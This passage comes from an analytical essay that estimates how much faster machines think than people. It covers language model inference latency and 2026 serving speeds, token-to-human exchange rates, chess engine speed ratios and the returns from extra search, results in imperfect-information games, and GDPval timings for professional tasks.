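where *L* is the number of layers, *C* is the number of operations one chip performs per second, and *R* is the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to move one byte. The smallest block of weights that keeps a chip fully busy has about *R* rows and *R* columns, and the chip must apply it to about *R* tokens at once. That makes *R*³ operations per layer, which take *R*³/*C* seconds. The width of the model doesn't appear in the formula, because a wider model can simply use more chips.

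An operator can run the model faster by using the chips less efficiently. If the blocks and the batch of tokens are all *k* times smaller, each chip has *k*³ times less work but does it *k* times less efficiently, so the time falls by a factor of *k*². Doubling the cost per token would then make the model four times faster.

An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second and reads 2 trillion bytes a second, so *R* is 156. With the constant factors restored and eight chips in each machine, one multiplication ideally takes 1.2 microseconds. Allowing for realistic efficiency and a fixed delay of 1.5 microseconds raises this to 4 or 5 microseconds. A model with 160 multiplications in sequence would need about 0.7 milliseconds per token, while a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word. If a token were a whole word, the machine would be about 350 times faster. It would use 512 to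 2,048 chips.

In practice, latency stops the scaling much sooner. Epoch AI reports that when the eight H100 chips in one machine combine their results through NVIDIA's standard software, the exchange takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If a model with 100 layers needs two exchanges per layer, the exchanges take at least 6 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 167 tokens a second. More bandwidth would barely help, because a signal of 10,000 numbers fills only 20 kilobytes, and Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth starts to matter only above 10 megabytes.

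With latency included, Epoch AI finds that the speed of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights. A model 100 times larger therefore runs about 10 times slower on the same chips. Speed also rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, so memory that is eight times faster only doubles the speed.

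Public figures fit these rules fairly well. In 2024 the chip company Groq served the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 at 1,050 and 330 tokens a second, according to *16 posts tagged "llm-performance"*, the programmer Willison's running record of model speeds. The square-root rule predicts a ratio of 3.0 between the two speeds, and the actual ratio was 3.2. On chips from Groq's competitor Cerebras, it was 4.

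Prices also suggest that latency matters. Willison notes that when Anthropic began selling a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Without latency, paying six times as much per token should buy 36 times the speed. This is only a hint, because the price may not reflect what the fast mode costs Anthropic to run.

### Speeds available in 2026

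The standard speed of leading models has hardly changed since Erdil wrote. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. NVIDIA estimates that the most popular AI coding tools run at about 60.

The fastest speeds, however, have risen by more than an order of magnitude, mainly on chips that store a model's weights in their own memory. Cerebras, which supplies the hardware for Ultrafast, makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer about the size of a dinner plate. VentureBeat (2026) reports that about 20 Cerebras systems together ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis verified the figure. The next fastest provider, which used GPUs, reached about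 146, and the median provider about 43.

Amazon claims higher speeds for Ergo, a model it released in December 2026. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026) reports over 400 tokens a second on the company's existing Trainium3 chip. Ergo reaches up to 2,200 on a new chip with more on-board memory, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). Ergo is a large model with 1.1 trillion weights, and it uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Both speeds are Amazon's own figures, and the faster mode is a limited preview.

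Smaller models run even faster. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, which uses technology NVIDIA bought from Groq, produced 3,431 tokens a second from the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 in a test by Artificial Analysis. StorageReview cautions that the test used a private, prerelease system, while the competing figures came from services open to customers. The Canadian company Taalas built the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip. The chip produces 17,000 tokens a second, according to *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026).

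The table converts these speeds into time per token. The last column extends Erdil's comparison with a typist to the newer speeds, using his ratio of 50 tokens to 20 words.

| Model | Tokens a second | Time per token | Lead over typing, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model of 2024, Erdil's figure | 50 | 20 ms | 1.3 |
| Ergo on Trainium3 | over 400 | 2.5 ms | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 1.3 ms | 2.5 |
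| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 1.0 ms | 2.6 |
| Ergo with the new chip | up to 2,200 | 0.45 ms | 2.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.29 ms | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 3.8 |

Only the bottom row is near four orders of magnitude, and it describes a July 2024 model that is tiny by 2026 standards. In two years, leading models went from about 20 times as fast as a typist to 300 times as fast.

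On the Groq 3 LPX, reading the weights now accounts for very little of the time needed to produce a token. Each rack has 256 chips, and NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of each as 150 trillion bytes a second. If all of them took part, they could read Gemma 4's weights in under two microseconds, even at two bytes per weight, but a token took 291 microseconds. The rest of the time goes to fixed delays and the long sequence of dependent calculations.

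Groq designed its system to reduce the fixed delays. In most systems, NVIDIA explains, one chip requests data, another confirms that it has the data, and the transfer may then compete with others for the same link. In the Groq system, software schedules every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the work begins. A chip can send each piece of a result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it on arrival.

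Time per token also no longer equals time per forward pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that pass the check and discarding the rest. Epoch AI finds that this can double a large model's speed without raising the cost or lowering the quality of its output. Cerebras used it for Kimi K2.6, so a full pass through that model probably takes longer than the millisecond in the table.

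Diffusion models go further by not generating tokens one at a time. They start with a text of blanks and fill in many positions at once, over several rounds. Willison recorded Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. Google compared its quality with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the company's cheapest models at the time.

### What a token is worth

Tokens per second measure how fast a machine writes, and people do not think at the speed they type. A fairer comparison needs an exchange rate, which is the number of tokens a model must write to accomplish what a person does in one second:

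**speed ratio = tokens per second / tokens per human second**

The machine's lead is largest when compared with typing, because people type more slowly than they speak (about 150 words a minute) or read (about 240). Epoch AI treats 10 tokens a second as human reading speed, which is also 240 words a minute by Erdil's conversion.

A calculation gives a different kind of rate, because the person and the model have to reach the same answer. For a calculation with two 15-digit numbers, a reasoning model uses 5,000 to 30,000 tokens and a person working on paper takes 720 seconds, so the model uses 7 to 42 tokens per second of human work.

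| Human activity | Tokens per human second | Lead of a model writing 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 60 words a minute | 2.5 | 300 times |
| Speaking, 150 words a minute | about 6 | 120 times |
| Reading, 240 words a minute | 10 | 75 times |
| Multiplying 15-digit numbers on paper | 7 to 42 | 18 to 107 times |

Multiplication is awkward for both people and models, so this result may not carry over to planning or research. But it shows that a model can write 300 times as fast as a person types and still finish a piece of reasoning only tens of times faster. The model's advantage would be smaller on some problems. For example, a person may see the solution to a visual puzzle in a few seconds without using words, while a model has to write out every attempt.

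In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister use a measure that does not depend on words, and estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a typist typing 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in other activities, including memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded.

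By that standard, a four-letter token carries about four bits, so 750 tokens a second carry about 3,000 bits a second, or 300 times the human rate. This agrees with the figure for typing, but the agreement is weak evidence because the estimate of the human rate is based partly on typing.

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. That omission matters more for robotics than for reasoning. A bigger problem for comparing thought is that bits measure how unpredictable an output is, not how much work went into it. Choosing one of 32 equally likely chess moves conveys five bits whether the player thinks for a second or an hour.

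One could also compare how many sequential steps neurons and models complete per second. A chain of neurons firing at 100 spikes a second has time for 100 steps, or 1,000 at the rate the chip engineer assumed. A model that does 200 matrix multiplications per pass and generates 750 tokens a second completes at most 150,000, or perhaps half that with speculative decoding. The model is then roughly two to three orders of magnitude faster, assuming that one spike is equivalent to one matrix multiplication, which nobody has established.

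Machines also have an advantage in reading, because a model already has all the tokens of a document and can process them in parallel. Cerebras reports that Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds to process 10,000 tokens of input, reason about them and write a 500-token answer. Writing the answer took about half a second at 981 tokens a second, so reading the input took at most 5.1 seconds. At four tokens to three words, the input is about 7,500 words, which a person reading at normal speed would need 31 minutes to read, at least 360 times as long.

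None of these comparisons shows a speed advantage close to seven orders of magnitude. At the conversion rates in the table, a machine would need to generate 25,000 to 420,000 tokens a second to think 10,000 times faster than a person, and 2.5 million to 42 million tokens a second to think a million times faster.

### How much faster a step could become

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern argues that language models are still far from any physical limit on speed. He starts from a demonstration where Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. He would not be surprised if combining every improvement he could list cut that to 10 milliseconds.

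That would be 150 times faster, but some of the gain comes from writing fewer tokens rather than from shorter steps. This would take a terser programming language and a vocabulary large enough to express a program in a handful of tokens. For the hardware, he suggests removing unneeded parts of the network, hardwiring the weights, using light instead of electricity, and running chips at 100 billion cycles a second in a pool of coolant.

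Wiring the weights into a chip has already worked on a small scale. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so at 17,000 tokens a second the Taalas chip computes each layer in under two microseconds. A neuron firing 100 times a second takes over 5,000 times as long per spike, which is close to the ratio of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares suggested for purpose-built circuits. But nobody can update the model without making a new chip, and Willison supposes that Taalas needs a long lead time for each new model. Taalas also had to store each weight in only three or six bits.

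The engineer's machine with a circuit for every weight shows how fast machine reasoning could become in principle. If each layer took ten clock cycles at the H100's speed, 100 layers would take about 0.6 microseconds. Adding another 0.6 microseconds for signals to cover the distance gives 1.2 microseconds per token, or about 800,000 tokens a second. That would be roughly a thousand times faster than Ultrafast and 300,000 times faster than a typist. This figure is optimistic because it leaves out the computation that draws on earlier tokens and assumes that thousands of chips can exchange results without any fixed delay. The machine would also need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The engineer expected nobody to build one, since slower machines that share circuits among weights earn far more from the same silicon.

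Current machines lose much more time to switching than to distance. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, report that sending data from one wafer to another took 5 microseconds in the system that ran Kimi K2.6. The next generation takes 3 microseconds, or 2 through a direct link. Light would travel several hundred metres in 2 or 3 microseconds. With about 20 wafers, the transfers add up to 100 microseconds per pass in the older system and 40 with direct links. Even if all other work took no time, 40 microseconds of transfers would limit the machine to 25,000 passes a second.

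Optical links can't reduce the delay due to distance by much, because signals in a wire already travel at two-thirds of the speed of light. Computing with light would speed up the arithmetic, but arithmetic takes little of the time when a model serves a single user. Removing the delays at each end of a link, as Groq's scheduling does with ordinary wires, would save more time.

Heat limits the clock speed. The H100 runs at 1.755 billion cycles a second, slightly below the average that Nordhaus gives for computers of 2000 to 2006, so almost all the progress since then has come from doing more work in each cycle. Cerebras doubled the clock speed of its wafer in 2026, but power use rose too. Xie and colleagues put the new three-wafer rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or up to 45 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 before. At 45 kilowatts, a wafer the size of a dinner plate gives off about 95 watts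 per square centimetre, as much as a desktop processor does. Another doubling by the same method would need much better cooling, and Gwern's 100 billion cycles a second is over fifty times the H100's clock speed.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the new system will run leading models at nearly 4,000 tokens a second. Their figure for the older system is 2,000, about twice the 981 that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6. Cerebras says it aims to double its speed roughly every year. Starting from 981 tokens a second, the speed would have to double more than eleven times to reach 2.5 million, the minimum for a millionfold lead.

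Faster steps may also be lower in quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model, produced over 1,200 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware in February 2026. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the smaller one finished much sooner, but the larger one drew a much better pelican. Ultrafast later brought a full-size model to 750 tokens a second, so better hardware can recover some of the speed lost by using a larger model. By Epoch AI's square-root rule, though, making a model ten times faster only by shrinking it would require removing 99 percent of its weights.

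## How speed converts into strength in strategy games

In strategy games, testers can measure both the quality of play and the time it takes. They can give a person and a program equal time and see how much better one of them plays, or restrict the program until the two play equally well and see how much less time it needs. Chess has the best records of both comparisons.

### How a chess program chooses a move

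A chess program, or engine, combines search with evaluation. The search goes through the engine's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. The evaluation scores each position where the search stops, with higher scores for positions that favor White and lower scores for those that favor Black. The engine then works back from these scores to the best move, assuming that White will always choose the highest score and Black the lowest. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, the program first searches to a depth of one ply (a single move by one side), then two plies, then three, until its time runs out.

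The number of positions multiplies with every ply. Most middlegame positions allow 20 to 40 moves, so an engine that examined them all would get no deeper than 8 or 10 plies, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish gets much deeper by pruning, which means dropping moves that look bad after a shallow search. At depth 50 it follows only about 1.5 moves per ply. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found.

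Because the tree grows exponentially, extra speed adds depth slowly. If an engine follows *b* moves at each ply, searching *d* plies takes about

**nodes = bᵈ**

An engine running a million times faster would search only four plies deeper with 30 moves per ply, but 34 plies deeper with 1.5 moves per ply.

Better pruning can therefore substitute for much faster hardware. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, shows that Stockfish 10 has to examine 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. The two searches are not fully equivalent, because Stockfish 17 skips more positions, but it also wins more games.

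Better evaluation can also replace search. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network that scores a position in under a microsecond. Its rival Lc0 uses a far larger network, which scores each position more accurately but evaluates roughly a thousand times fewer positions in the same time. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, a tester found that Lc0 evaluating a single position played about as well as Stockfish 10 evaluating 4,500. A year earlier, one Lc0 position had been equivalent to only 750.

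### The margin at equal time

On the Elo scale, if one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

For a rating lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. Over 100 games, that player should score about 91 points. With a rating lead of 200 points, the stronger player should score about 76.

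Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player in history, reached his peak rating of 2,882 in 2014. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, an experiment by a hobby programmer, reports that the main engine lists rated Stockfish 13 at 3,500 to 3,600 in 2021, which is 600 to 700 points higher. A player rated 700 points below an opponent should score less than two points in 100 games, equivalent to one draw in every 29 games and no wins.

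The two ratings come from separate pools, however. Engines earn theirs mostly by playing other engines, and an Elo difference has a clear meaning only among players who face the same opponents. Some rating lists have put Stockfish 15.1 above 4,000. Its developers think it is almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a human would have to play it enough times to get at least a few draws and wins.

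In the 2020 forum discussion *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, compared engines' ratings against people with their ratings against other engines. Engines that had performed at about 2,700 in tournaments against people had somewhat lower ratings on a leading engine list, despite running on much better hardware there. He concluded that an engine rated 2,700 on the list would outperform a human rated 2,700, probably by 200 rating points or more. But he didn't think an engine rated 3,600 would necessarily perform at 3,600 against people.

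A 700-point rating lead is about the gap between Carlsen and a strong club player. Newman thinks the best engines are dramatically better than any human but not "lightyears ahead", because they can't do a lifetime's work in a second. That is a claim about speed, so a rating gap alone can't settle it.

### How little time an engine needs

The most direct evidence comes from a match in which the grandmaster Sergei Erenburg had 30 times as much time as the chess engine Komodo. Erenburg, rated just under 2,600, had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Komodo had three minutes plus one second a move. Erenburg had White in every game, and Komodo ran on one core of a laptop and did not calculate during his turns. Komodo won 3.5 to 0.5.

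Kaufman estimated that Komodo would have been Erenburg's equal in a normal game if it searched about 10,000 positions a second. It searched nearly two million a second on that laptop, which makes it about 200 times as fast as a grandmaster of the same strength. He guessed that Stockfish 11 would need only half as many positions, which would raise the ratio to about 400.

Four games are weak evidence, and another participant doubted the estimate. Programs of the 1970s and 1980s searched 5,000 positions a second, and none played like a grandmaster. But their pruning and evaluation were much cruder than a modern engine's, so the comparison doesn't show how well a modern engine would play at that speed.

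The hobby programmer's experiment set a higher standard, using the engine Fruit 2.2.1 as a stand-in for a top human. The Swedish Chess Computer Association had rated Fruit at 2,830 on an old 1.2-gigahertz computer, using a scale it calibrated with hundreds of games between computers and people. Stockfish 13 could beat Fruit while examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move, and could beat a good club player with fewer than 1,000.

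One core of a desktop processor runs Stockfish at about 1.29 million positions a second, so 100,000 take 0.078 seconds. A player who has two hours for 40 moves can spend 180 seconds on each:

**180 seconds / 0.078 seconds ≈ 2,300**

At equal strength, one core is therefore about 2,300 times as fast as a world-class player, or 3.4 orders of magnitude.

Two other tests with different engines give similar figures. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 reached 2,802 points with 68,000 positions per move and 2,977 with 137,000. Alayan limited Stockfish 11 to 120,000 positions per move and played it against Gaviota, an engine rated 2,861. Stockfish scored 54.5 percent over 200 games, although Gaviota had about 150 times as much time.

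No human took part in these position-limited tests, so the comparison with humans depends on how engine ratings correspond to human ratings. The 180-second figure also favors the machine, because a master is unlikely to need that long for every move. If a top player were just as strong with 18 seconds, the ratio would fall to 230. But masters play worse when they hurry, so the engine would have a weaker opponent to match.

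Using more cores raises the ratio. A 2021 desktop processor ran Stockfish 8 at 71 million positions a second. At that rate, 100,000 positions would take 1.4 milliseconds, about 130,000 times as fast as the human. This is an upper limit, because splitting such a short search among many cores wastes much of the work. Longer searches split well. In Stockfish's own tests, running eight threads instead of one raised the rating by 179 points, while giving one thread eight times as much time raised it by 218.

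Newman's claim still holds on these figures. In one second, a single core can match about 38 minutes of a top player's play, or 13 moves. Someone who thought about chess for eight hours a day over 50 years would spend about 530 million seconds on it. The core would need more than two and a half days to play as many moves at that standard as the person would in those 50 years, and the whole processor would need over an hour. Computers' lead in chess is still far larger than "not lightyears ahead" suggests, but it is eight or nine orders of magnitude smaller than their lead in multiplication.

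An engine can also play well without any search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The network then chose moves from those predictions alone and played at grandmaster level against people. Nearly every game leads to positions that never occurred in training, so memorisation can't explain the result. The network remained weaker than Stockfish.

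The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games, where people have only a few seconds per move. If it needs 10 milliseconds for a decision and its opponents take five seconds, it is 500 times as fast. It would be 18,000 times as fast as a player who takes three minutes, but a player with that much time would also play better.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network trained to play well rather than to imitate a chess engine that searches. In one test position, it found the only move that draws by recognising a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Recognising such patterns reduces the search needed during play because the network learned them during training. In 2021, Andy Jones measured this trade-off between training and search in the board game Hex and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times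 as much search.

### What more thinking buys

The same engine can have a very large speed ratio but only a modest margin in strength, because strength rises only with the logarithm of thinking time. Increasing Stockfish 8's search from 68,000 to 17.5 million positions per move, a factor of 256, raised its rating by 500 points.

The gain also shrinks as the engine gets stronger. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester played Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as long as the other. The shortest games allowed about 10 seconds a side. Another forum member added up the results:

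| Thinking time, relative to the shortest games | Rating gained in total | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 |
| 4 times | 277 | 133 |
| 8 times | 389 | 112 |
| 16 times | 490 | 101 |
| 32 times | 583 | 93 |
| 64 times | 656 | 73 |
| 128 times | 715 | 59 |
| 256 times | 766 | 51 |

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, estimated around 1980, when programs were much weaker, that each doubling of speed added about 100 rating points. The data for Stockfish 8 cover a wider range of search sizes than the data for Komodo. Stockfish 8 gained 335 points when its search grew from 4,300 to 8,500 positions per move, but 14 points when it grew from 8.7 million to 17.5 million. In 2022, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso reported the same broad pattern in chess and Go, where steady gains in strength required exponential growth in computing power.

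Making an engine a million times faster amounts to about 20 doublings. What they are worth depends on where the engine starts:

| Engine and starting point | Gain from the nearest measured doubling | Estimated gain from 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, 4,300 positions per move | 335 | about 1,430 |
| Komodo 9.3, 10-second games | 144 | 860 to 1,030 |
| Stockfish 8, 17.5 million positions per move | 14 | about 40, at most 280 |

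The first estimate is based mostly on measurements, because the data for Stockfish 8 cover 12 of the 20 doublings. For Komodo, the lower figure comes from a curve that a forum member fitted to the scores in *Doubling of time control*. The higher figure assumes that each further doubling gains 14 percent less than the one before, the average decline in the table of Komodo's results.

The four most recent gains in the last row were 35, 28, 20 and 14 points. If gains keep shrinking by about a quarter with each doubling, all future doublings together would add about 40 points. With that lead, the faster copy would score 56 out of 100 against the slower one, a small advantage even for a millionfold speed-up (about 20 doublings). If the gain instead stayed at 14 points per doubling, 20 doublings would add 280 points.

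These estimates reflect the nature of chess as much as the value of thinking. Two strong engines draw most of their games from balanced openings, and the draws keep their ratings close even when one side plays better. The Stockfish FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner clearly outplayed its opponent, but its score of 58.5 percent corresponds to a lead of only 60 rating points.

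In the test where one side had eight times as long, that side won 561 games and lost 5, but its lead was only 218 points because the other 434 games were drawn. Kaufman raised the same problem in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, where 85 percent of the early games at the fastest setting were draws. In *I try to see how many nodes do engines need*, Stockfish with 50,000 positions per move beat Stockfish with 5,000 by 39.5 to 0.5, but games between 50 million and 5 million were usually drawn.

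Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from positions that favour one side. In 60-second games, Stockfish 17 was 72 rating points stronger than Stockfish 14 from ordinary openings and 164 points stronger from lopsided ones, so the size of a rating gap depends heavily on the conditions of the match.

From the lopsided openings, the gap between the two versions was about 165 points in both 10-second and 60-second games. But to draw level, Stockfish 14, the weaker version, needed six times as much time in the 10-second games and 16 times as much in the 60-second games.

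By March 2026, a forum member in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* claimed that the best engines gain almost nothing from doubling their speed, where they had once gained about 70 Elo points. Another participant disputed the reasoning. The thread also includes a suggestion that a game such as shogi, which becomes more complicated the further one looks ahead, would reward speed for longer. That seems likely, because extra thinking can improve play more in a game where current play is further from perfect. We therefore can't assume that returns shrink at the same rate in research or business strategy as in chess, since current results in those fields may be much further from perfect. The returns from letting language models reason for longer also need to be measured separately.

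### Hidden information and more players

In poker and Stratego, unlike chess, players can't see the whole position, so an engine can't search ahead from a known one. It also has to vary its play, because opponents can exploit predictable bluffs. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2022) explained that for these reasons the methods of AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, do not transfer easily to these games.

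Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges pieces secretly and tries to capture the opponent's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at 10⁵³⁵, which makes search difficult. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that does not search at all. DeepMind trained it by having it play against itself to find a strategy that no opponent could exploit.

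According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people and reached third place on the Gravon game site. This made it an expert but not yet the best player. Its 84 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 290 Elo points over those opponents.

In 2025 a newer program, Ataraxos, played a long series against Pim Niemeijer, whom a veteran of every world championship since 1997 called the best Stratego player ever. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He could look for weaknesses from game to game, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. If the program had been no more likely to win than to lose, the probability of a result at least this good would have been less than 0.00026, which is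 consistent with 15 wins and one loss, excluding draws.

The newest result comes from Generals.io, a real-time game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on the public ladder. It also beat the two strongest humans by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18, which correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

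The margins are smaller than the 600 to 700 points in chess, but each Elo point represents more skill in Stratego. Even a perfect player loses some games when the opponent's position is hidden and both sides must gamble, so competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess.

Much of the machine's speed in these games was used for practice. The simulator that Straka and colleagues released can produce over 40 million frames a second on one GPU, which lets a program play far more games in a week than a person could in a lifetime. Because the games can run side by side, this higher throughput made the program stronger without making any single decision faster.

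A poker program has reached superhuman strength with only a small speed advantage over humans. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It took about 20 seconds per hand when playing against copies of itself, which its developers considered roughly twice as fast as professionals play, an advantage of about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

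In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time, so winning depends on persuading the others. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, scored more than double the human average, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once, but it did not surpass the best human players. Faster reasoning could not have shortened the games much, because Cicero had to wait for six people to answer its messages.

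### How soon a solved game becomes a fast one

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil called it nearly a tautology that machines do a task far faster than people whenever they can do it at all. We can test this claim in chess because there are records from the period when machines were good but slow.

The commercial engines of 1997 were 300 to 400 points weaker than Kasparov. If each doubling of their time gained them 70 to 100 points, they would have needed three to six doublings to match him, or 8 to 50 times as long as he had. Erdil's "orders of magnitude" would then be one or two. Gwern doubted that the engines could have caught up even with that much time, partly because a typical PC had perhaps 16 megabytes of memory, which a longer search soon fills.

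Deep Blue closed the gap with hardware. It combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 IBM chips designed for chess, and Newman suggests that Kasparov in effect faced a large team. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, so its speed ratio against the champion was close to one. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Stockfish 13 plays at a similar level with fewer than 100,000 positions, about 360,000 times fewer than Deep Blue examined in three minutes.

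Ordinary computers caught up within a decade. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the crossing to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish list and the highest-rated human, Kasparov, had 2,851. The table shows how the speed ratio changed:

| Year | Machine | Speed ratio at top human strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Commercial PC | 1/50 to 1/8 |
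| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 1 |
| 2006 | PC running Rybka | about 1 or slightly more |
| 2021 | One core running Stockfish 13 | about 2,300 |

After reaching parity on a PC, engines took about 15 years to become 2,300 times as fast as the best humans, doubling their lead every 16 months. Faster hardware explains little of this. The hobby programmer estimated that one core of his modern PC was about six times as fast as the old machine on which Fruit earned its rating. The remaining factor of nearly 400 came from programs that needed to search fewer positions or searched them more efficiently.

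This agrees with a version of the claim that Erdil accepts as partly true. He thinks the computing a machine needs to match the best humans falls steeply, so the machine goes from much slower than them to much faster in a short time. On this view, the change comes from progress in software rather than from the serial speed of computers.

"Soon" is still an exaggeration for chess. AI Impacts counts about 49 years from the first beginner-level program to superhuman play, and the large speed lead on ordinary computers appeared only after that. Another commenter gave a reason to discount older successes: until recently, hardware became orders of magnitude faster within two decades, so tasks that machines had already mastered got faster without further effort. Clock speeds have barely risen since about 2006, so the same speedup is no longer assured for newly mastered tasks.

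Gwern's main objection was that people once made better use of extra time in correspondence chess than computers did, because they searched more selectively. If human search scales better, giving both sides more time favors the human, and the machine's lead at short time limits is weak evidence about hard problems that take weeks.

Engines have since learned to search selectively. Stockfish searches 1.5 moves per ply and skips nearly all the others, a kind of selection people used to do better. Gwern reported that some computer-chess enthusiasts believed correspondence experts working with engines could still beat engines alone, but he knew of no proper test.

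The slow stage could return on other tasks. One commenter pointed out that if future systems use long searches to improve their answers, they might again be slower than people on the hardest problems, though still faster on easy ones. Chess engines got past that stage because programmers could test every improvement in thousands of quick games, each with an exact result.

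## How fast machines finish open-ended work

Chess players and engines are easy to compare because every game has an exact result. A legal memo or a research paper has no such result, so someone must judge whether the machine's version is as good as the human one before comparing how long each took. That judgement often takes far longer than the machine took to do the work.

### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) timed OpenAI's models on ordinary professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs, which span 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The tasks produce files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's version with the human one, without being told which was which. The published set has 220 tasks. Each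 model did every task three times, and three people graded each result.

The study measured how long each side took rather than giving both the same time limit. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, by their own estimates, which other reviewers checked. GPT-5's time is the average time OpenAI's servers took to return the finished work. By these measures, GPT-5 was 90 times faster, which works out to about four and a half minutes per task.

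The figure of 90 is not a speed ratio at equal quality, because graders preferred GPT-5's version in only 39 percent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also estimated how long a professional would take who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

**time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time**

Here *w* is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work. Checking a result took 109 minutes on average. For GPT-5 the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. A professional who keeps asking the model until it produces an acceptable result would need about 291 minutes, 1.39 times faster than working without it.

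| Model | Model's time per task | Win rate | Lead on running time alone | Lead with one try | Lead with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 minutes | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 2.2 minutes | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 2.5 minutes | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 minutes | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

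GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it would have made the professional slower. GPT-5 took almost four times as long per task but saved the most time because its work was good enough more often.

Faster hardware would change these results very little. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speedup with repeated tries would have risen from 1.39x to 1.45x. Improving the quality of its work would help more. The speedup with one try would be 2.1x at a win rate of 80 percent, and 3.6x if every result were acceptable. It could not go much higher while a person still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

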